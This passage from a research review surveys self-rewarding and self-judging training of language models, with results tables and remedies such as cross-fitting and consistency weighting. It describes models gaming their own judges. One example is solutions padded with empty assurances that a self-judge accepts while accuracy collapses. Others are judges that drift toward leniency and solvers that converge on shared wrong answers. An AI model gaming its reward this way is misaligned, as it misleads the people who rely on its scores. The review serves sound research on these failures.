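An earlier version of the remedy had a similar limit. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave judges their own answers as a reference but let them reach any verdict. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, this beat ordinary judging only for judges that answered more than half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ across datasets.

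A judge's errors limit training more as the policy improves. When Kim and colleagues graded models against a judge's own answers, the grades overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the judge shared some of their mistakes, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A policy that became more accurate than its judge would lose reward for correctly answering questions the judge got wrong, and gain reward for repeating the judge's errors.

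Matching also requires correct answers that are easy to compare. It works for GSM8K because correct solutions to a problem end in the same number, but good explanations of why a bridge closed may have hardly a sentence in common. A judge could write its own explanation first, but it would then have to decide whether the candidate was equally good, which is the kind of judgment that matching was meant to replace. Zhou suggests that the judge could instead commit to a rubric or to tests that a computer can run, but did not try either.

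## Evidence from self-rewarding and self-evaluating training

A model may catch fewer of its own mistakes than a separate judge would. Suppose a model gets 30 percent of problems wrong, and a separate judge accepts 90 percent of the correct answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones. About 9 percent of the accepted answers are wrong, so training on them should help. If the model judges itself and still accepts 90 percent of the correct answers but also 80 percent of the wrong ones, about 28 percent of the accepted answers are wrong, which is hardly better than accepting everything.

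The judge may also change during training, because it shares its weights with the writer. Its blind spots can then shrink, grow or move, and its scores from different rounds are no longer comparable. A developer can prevent this by using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge, as Motwani and colleagues did for short stories and Kwan and colleagues for search tasks. In most self-rewarding systems, developers let the judge change because they hope it will improve along with the writer. These systems therefore differ in this respect from the three-answer game, in which the judge stays fixed.

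*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes an extreme case, in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current model. Suppose training uses a DPO-style coefficient β, takes the current model as the reference and fits the reward differences exactly. For any two answers y and y', the next model then satisfies

log(π_next(y) / π_next(y')) = (1 + 1/β) · log(π(y) / π(y'))

The judge changes every round, but it always scores the writer's more likely answers higher. With β = 1, each round squares the odds between two answers. If the model is three times as likely to give a wrong answer as the right one, the odds become 9 to 1 after one round and 81 to 1 after two. This kind of training helps when the model's most likely answer is right and does harm when it is wrong.

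### Early gains and a more lenient judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 2 70B and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each one three times on a five-point scale. The researchers then used DPO to train it on the answers with the highest and lowest average grades. The updated model wrote and graded the answers in the next round.

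| | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average length (characters) | Judge's agreement with human rankings | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| After one round | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% | 59.3% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% | 57.7% |

The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers, and the GPT-4 evaluation was not corrected for length. The researchers also did a blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts and preferred those from the later versions. People may favour longer answers too, so this doesn't settle how much of the gain was real. The drop on GSM8K is small enough to be due to chance.

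The judge improved without any new examples of grading, which suggests that getting better at following instructions also made the model better at grading. However, the test used human-written answers, while training increasingly relied on the judge's grades for long answers written by the model. A judge can improve on this test and still have a blind spot for some of the model's long answers.

The system also relied on an outside model. Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2's comparisons of successive checkpoints to decide when to stop each round. They caution that they ran only one short series of rounds and did not establish whether the model could exploit its own judge.

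*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds explicit training for the judge. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes seven answers to each prompt and grades each answer eleven times. It also acts as a "meta-judge", which compares pairs of its own gradings and picks the one it judges more accurate. The first two rounds train the model on both its preferred answers and its preferred gradings, and the last two train it only on answers.

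The researchers also controlled length by choosing the shortest answer with nearly the top score as the winner and the longest answer with nearly the bottom score as the loser. Average length stayed close to 2,000 characters while the length-controlled win rate rose.

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With meta-judge | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
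| Without meta-judge | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |

These gains are better evidence of improvement than the earlier ones, because longer answers can't explain them. They still depend on a GPT-4 judge, which may share the model's preferences.

The judge improved much less. On 170 fixed pairs of answers, the original model agreed with GPT-4 56.0 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent after four rounds. Agreement was 64.5 percent on pairs that combined the judge's highest-ranked and lowest-ranked answers out of seven. Training uses pairs of this kind, which may explain how a weak judge could still provide a useful signal. The version without a meta-judge reached 64.4 percent on the same test, so the extra training had little lasting effect by this measure. Agreement with human rankings rose at first but did not keep rising.

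The judge became more lenient. When the researchers had successive versions of the judge grade answers from the original model, the average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. The answers all came from the same model, so the change was in the judge. The likely cause is the meta-judge, which chose the grading that gave the higher score 63 percent of the time at first and 98 percent a round later. Raising every grade by the same amount would not change the ranking, but grades near the top of the scale leave little room to tell good answers apart.

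### When winners and losers grow alike

Improvement can also weaken the training signal. If the model's best and worst answers are both good, comparing them teaches it little. Wang, Wang and colleagues measured this in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) while training Llama-3.1-8B on its own verdicts. Over four rounds, the quality gap between winning and losing answers, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its original size. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar.

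The gradient of the DPO loss shows why this slows learning. For a winner y⁺ and a loser y⁻, its size is

β · (1 − σ(r̂)) · ‖∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)‖

where r̂ measures how far the model already favours the winner, relative to the reference model. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that, under a smoothness condition, the last factor is at most a constant times the distance between the two internal representations. As the representations converge, the update that raises the winner's probability almost cancels the one that lowers the loser's.

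One variant of self-rewarding training usually takes the losing answer in each preference pair from the starting model. To find a better winning answer, it trains a temporary model on these pairs, has that model answer the same prompts, and uses its best answer if the judge scores it above the current winner. A model trained this way won 29.4 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 19.7 percent for one trained by ordinary self-rewarding with a similar amount of computation.

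This seems to contradict the summarization experiment by Munos and colleagues, in which the model trained against a fixed opponent did worst. In that experiment, the old answers were the opponents and may have become too easy to beat. In the newer method, the judge picks the winner from recent answers, and the old answer is used only as a contrast.

A fading signal is a different problem from drift into a blind spot. When the signal fades because both answers are good, the model stops improving but keeps what it has learned. Under judge 1 in the three-answer game, the signal stayed strong while the model got worse, because the empty answer kept beating the accurate one 70 percent of the time. The signal faded only once nearly every answer was empty. A weak signal therefore shows that the model has settled, but not whether it has settled on good answers. A developer can find out by scoring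 the winners and losers with a trusted measure during training. The winners will still score slightly better than the losers if the signal is fading harmlessly, and worse if the model is drifting.

Restoring the training signal doesn't correct the judge. If the judge overrates empty answers, pairing them with weak old answers gives the model a clearer signal to write more empty answers.

### When the judge has to choose anyway

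DPO needs a winner even when two answers are about equally good. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, studied what happens when a small model keeps making such choices. An answer's reward was the amount by which training had already raised its log-probability:

r(y) = log π(y) − log μ(y)

where μ is the model before training. They used this reward because models with about 7 billion parameters graded answers poorly when prompted to do so. Like the log-probability reward above, it comes from the current model and changes every round.

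The remedy compares the current model's ranking of five answers with the previous model's ranking. Let C be the share of pairs that the two models order the same way, averaged over prompts. Training puts weight C on the chosen preference and 1 − C on its reverse. If the models agree on seven of ten pairs, C is 0.7, and the training target is a 70 percent preference instead of certainty. The table gives the average accuracy of Llama-3 on five sets of questions with known answers.

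| Rounds of self-rewarding | Ordinary method | With consistency weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

Under the ordinary method, accuracy barely moved for two rounds and then fell by twelve points in the next three. The accuracy of Llama-2, a weaker model, fell from 49.4 to 40.1 percent in two rounds. When Wang, He and colleagues replaced its self-judgments with those of an outside reward model, helped by the correct answers, its accuracy rose to 59.4 percent. The decline was therefore caused by the unreliable self-judgments rather than by repeated DPO.

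The judgments were also unstable. After two rounds, the ordinary Llama-3 model reversed 54 percent of the previous version's preferences, compared with 8 percent under consistency weighting. These reversals look more like noise than a fixed blind spot. Egashira and colleagues found moderate random errors fairly harmless, but their checker stayed the same. Here, each round's mistakes changed the next round's judge, so errors that began as noise could accumulate.

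Consistency weighting would not detect a stable blind spot. If two successive versions both prefer the empty answer to the accurate one, they agree perfectly, and the preference gets full weight.

### Accuracy that rises and then collapses

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Micah Rentschler and Jesse Roberts used a judge that seemed to work very well at first. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, with six solutions to each problem. The current model then read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability of "yes".

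Although the self-judge had no access to the answer key, accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, almost as fast as in a control run that used the key as the reward. When the researchers continued training well past this point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. They show the fall in a chart but don't state its size.

The late solutions were full of empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and many repeated the final answer over and over. In one problem, a customer had ordered food worth $15 and needed $18 for free delivery. The model gave the answer, 12, before any working. It then wrote that the order already came to $18 and still concluded that the customer had to spend $12 more.

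This run resembles the three-answer game under judge 1, where a real improvement also came before the takeover. Here, the judge scored one solution at a time instead of comparing it with an opponent's answer, but each solution still had to beat the model's other current attempts, as in GRPO.

The collapse probably did not require a judge that changed during training. In shorter runs, Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between using the current model as the judge and using a frozen copy of the starting model. With two other frozen judges, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, accuracy peaked and began to decline even in those shorter runs. They did not report a long run with a frozen self-judge, so their results don't show whether freezing it would have delayed the collapse. Averaging the verdicts of four judges, three of them frozen, made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

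Showing the judge a few correct answers worked much better. For a random share of the problems, the judge read the correct answer before giving its verdict, but the writer never saw it. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge saw answers to 10 percent of the problems and declined only slightly when it saw answers to 1 percent.

The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few answers were enough. Suppose an empty assurance raises the judge's probability of "yes" from 90 to 99 percent. The reward rises by ln(0.99/0.90), or about 0.1. If the judge can detect that the solution is wrong, the probability might instead be 0.1 percent, which lowers the reward by ln(0.99/0.001), or about 6.9. With correct answers on 1 percent of problems, the average penalty for being wrong is about 0.07, close to the gain from the assurance. With correct answers on 10 percent, it is 0.69, far more than that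 gain. A reward of one for acceptance and zero for rejection would not produce such large penalties, so correct answers on 1 percent of problems might have less effect.

### Two models that agree on the same mistake

Errors can also spread between two models when neither acts as a judge. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Frontiers*, studied a system in which a proposer reads a document and writes a question with an answer, and a solver tries to answer the question by searching. Both start from the same model. The solver's reward depends on matching the proposer's answer. The proposer's reward depends on k, the number of the solver's five attempts that match:

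f(k) = (5 − k)/4 if k is between 1 and 4, and 0 if k is 0 or 5

The proposer therefore earns the most from questions that the solver gets "right" once in five attempts. A question with a wrong answer earns nothing unless the solver makes the same mistake at least once.

Suppose a document states that a bridge opened in 1932 and reopened in 1951 after repairs, and the proposer gives 1951 as the opening date. At first the solver answers 1932 every time, and the proposer earns nothing. If questions with this mistake enter the solver's training, the solver may start to answer 1951. The proposer then earns a reward for its next question about the bridge, which makes it more likely to write similar questions.

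Chen and colleagues measured how often the solver matched a wrong answer from the proposer, which they call false agreement. They saved the questions and answers during training and later had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra check them against the source documents. GPT-6 Astra could settle about 86 percent of the cases. Over three rounds, false agreement rose from 0.4 to 6.1 percent of answer pairs for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.3 to 8.8 percent for a 9-billion-parameter model.

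The solver can also lose credit for a correct answer because the proposer's answer is wrong. Since every other correct answer counts as agreement,

agreement rate − solver's accuracy = false agreement − lost credit

This is the judge–truth gap with the proposer's answer in place of the judge. In the first round, lost credit exceeded false agreement, so the agreement rate understated accuracy. By the third round, the larger model's agreement rate was 75.2 percent and its accuracy was 68.9 percent. The 6.3-point gap equals 8.8 points of false agreement minus 2.5 points of lost credit.

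The proposer and solver drift together here even though no judge compares pairs of answers. Training moves the solver toward the proposer's answers, and moves the proposer toward questions where the solver sometimes gives those answers. This resembles self-play under judge 1, except that the standard also changes, because the proposer writes a new answer key for every question. Their shared mistakes therefore don't have to match a flaw that existed before training.

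Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. Repeated verification has the model answer each question three times with the document and three times without it, and keeps the question only if the two majority answers match. Cross-fitting divides the documents into two groups, trains an extra solver on each, and sets the proposer's reward for a question using the extra solver that did not train on that question's document. The main solver still trains on all the documents.

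| | False agreement in round 3 (4B, 9B) | Average benchmark accuracy (4B, 9B) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 38.4%, 40.9% |
| Ordinary training | 6.1%, 8.8% | 40.0%, 42.8% |
| Repeated verification | 5.7%, 7.2% | 40.7%, 43.6% |
| Cross-fitting | 3.0%, 3.7% | 48.8%, 51.2% |
| Both remedies | 2.0%, 1.7% | 49.1%, 51.5% |

Ordinary training barely improved the models' benchmark scores, but it did not lower them, even as false agreement grew. Cross-fitting improved the scores much more. The main solver's training rule did not change, so the benefit must have come through the proposer, which wrote different questions and gave correct answers more often. For the larger model, the share of correct answers rose from 73.7 to 85.1 percent.

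A further test held 3,000 questions and their answers fixed and changed only the solver that gave the feedback.

| Feedback solver | False agreement (4B, 9B) |
|---|---|
| The usual solver | 5.8%, 7.3% |
| A separate solver trained on the same documents | 6.4%, 8.7% |
| A solver trained on a random half of the questions | 5.0%, 6.2% |
| A solver trained on other documents | 0.4%, 0.1% |

A separate solver helped only when it had not learned the same mistakes from the same documents. Cross-fitting can't remove errors that both solvers learned before this training began, and GPT-6 Astra may share some of those errors. Cross-fitting also increased the reserved computing budget by more than 70 percent, although half as much extra training gave nearly the same result in the replay test.

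### Filtering the training tasks

Cross-fitting changes where the feedback comes from, whereas *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) examines which tasks enter training. In that study, a proposer writes a short Python program with an input, and a solver predicts the output. A filter runs each program twice and admits it only if it works and gives the same output both times.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with two kinds of reward for the solver. One was based on comparing its prediction with the program's real output. The other was the share of the solver's 16 predictions that matched it, so if 12 were the same, each of those 12 earned 0.75. They repeated the experiment in a toy language whose programs always output a single definite number. The ranges in the table cover different rewards for the proposer.

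| Solver's reward | Python, filtered | Python, unfiltered | Toy language, filtered | Toy language, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | 71% | 0.2–0.6% | 61% | 50–58% |
| Agreement with itself | 67% | 0.2–0.7% | 60–63% | 18–38% |

Accuracy started at about 14 percent in Python and 53 percent in the toy language. Rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding correct predictions when the filter was used, but every Python run collapsed without it.

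The two rewards failed for different reasons. With the agreement reward, the solver learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Within about 200 steps, agreement was nearly complete and accuracy was nearly zero. Every prediction then earned the same reward, so the training signal disappeared here too, but after a collapse instead of an improvement. With the real-output reward, the unfiltered tasks included programs whose output varied from run to run, so there was often no correct prediction to learn.

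Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the data matters more than designing the reward. Their Python results support this, but in the toy language, which can't produce ambiguous programs, whether unfiltered training did harm depended on the reward. Models rewarded for real outputs stayed near their starting accuracy, while those rewarded for agreement fell well below it. The filter also brings in outside information, because it runs the programs. The study therefore shows that a model can learn from its own agreement when something else ensures that the tasks have definite answers.

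Preference self-play often uses a fixed list of prompts, so it may have no proposer that could fill training with bad tasks. The closest equivalent to the filter would be to drop prompts on which the judge is unreliable, which requires some way to identify those prompts.

The average score on a broad benchmark can hold steady even after a model has lost the ability it was being trained for. Pu and colleagues trained with the agreement reward while letting a fixed share of the programs that failed the check through the filter. When that share was 5 percent, the gap between reward and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy hardly changed. At 40 percent, accuracy on predicting outputs fell to 0.4 percent, while the average over a broader mix of tasks was 32.9 percent, slightly above its starting value of 31.3.

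### What goes with each outcome

The experiments ended in very different ways, from steady gains to complete collapse.

| Outcome | Where it occurred | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gains throughout | Yuan and colleagues; *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Two to four rounds, changing judge, quality measured mainly by GPT-4 |
| Plateau | *J-Zero* with a frozen judge | Separate reward model, runs stopped at the first decline |
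| Flat accuracy, rising approval | Zhou's mathematics experiment | Two rounds, writer not allowed to reason |
| Small gains, rising false agreement | Chen and colleagues, ordinary training | Three rounds, proposer writes the answer key |
| Gains, then decline | Wang, He and colleagues, ordinary method; Rentschler and Roberts | Long training, no correct answers available to the judge |
| Collapse below the start | Pu and colleagues, unfiltered Python | Tasks without definite answers |

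Many of the gains came after shorter training than the declines did. In the *CREAM* experiments, the ordinary method looked harmless for Llama-3 after two rounds, and the extent of the damage it could do became clear only after three more. Neither of the first two studies went past four rounds, so with more training their gains might have continued or might have reversed in the same way.

The model's ability as a judge matters too. Llama-2 declined sooner than Llama-3 under the same method. Qwen3-4B-Base judged solutions well enough to triple its accuracy on school mathematics before it learned to write wrong solutions that it would accept as correct. In Zhou's experiment, which used a related model on the same problems, the judge accepted most wrong answers from the start, and accuracy never rose.

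In these experiments, training sometimes improved and sometimes worsened performance, both with judges that changed and with judges that were frozen. The most effective remedies added information that the model's current verdicts could not supply, such as correct answers for a few problems, feedback from a solver trained on other documents, or results from a test that runs the program. Consistency weighting is a partial exception because it used only the model's previous version, but its benefit was largest where the verdicts were unstable.

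The gains are also less certain than the declines, because most of the evidence for gains in the first two studies comes from GPT-4 comparisons, while researchers measured the declines using answer keys or program outputs. Yuan and colleagues' model did not improve on GSM8K, which has an answer key.

No experiment in the table compares a fixed opponent with a changing one. Wang, Wang and colleagues came closest by taking losing answers from the starting model, but they also changed how they chose the winning answers, and their judge changed in every round.
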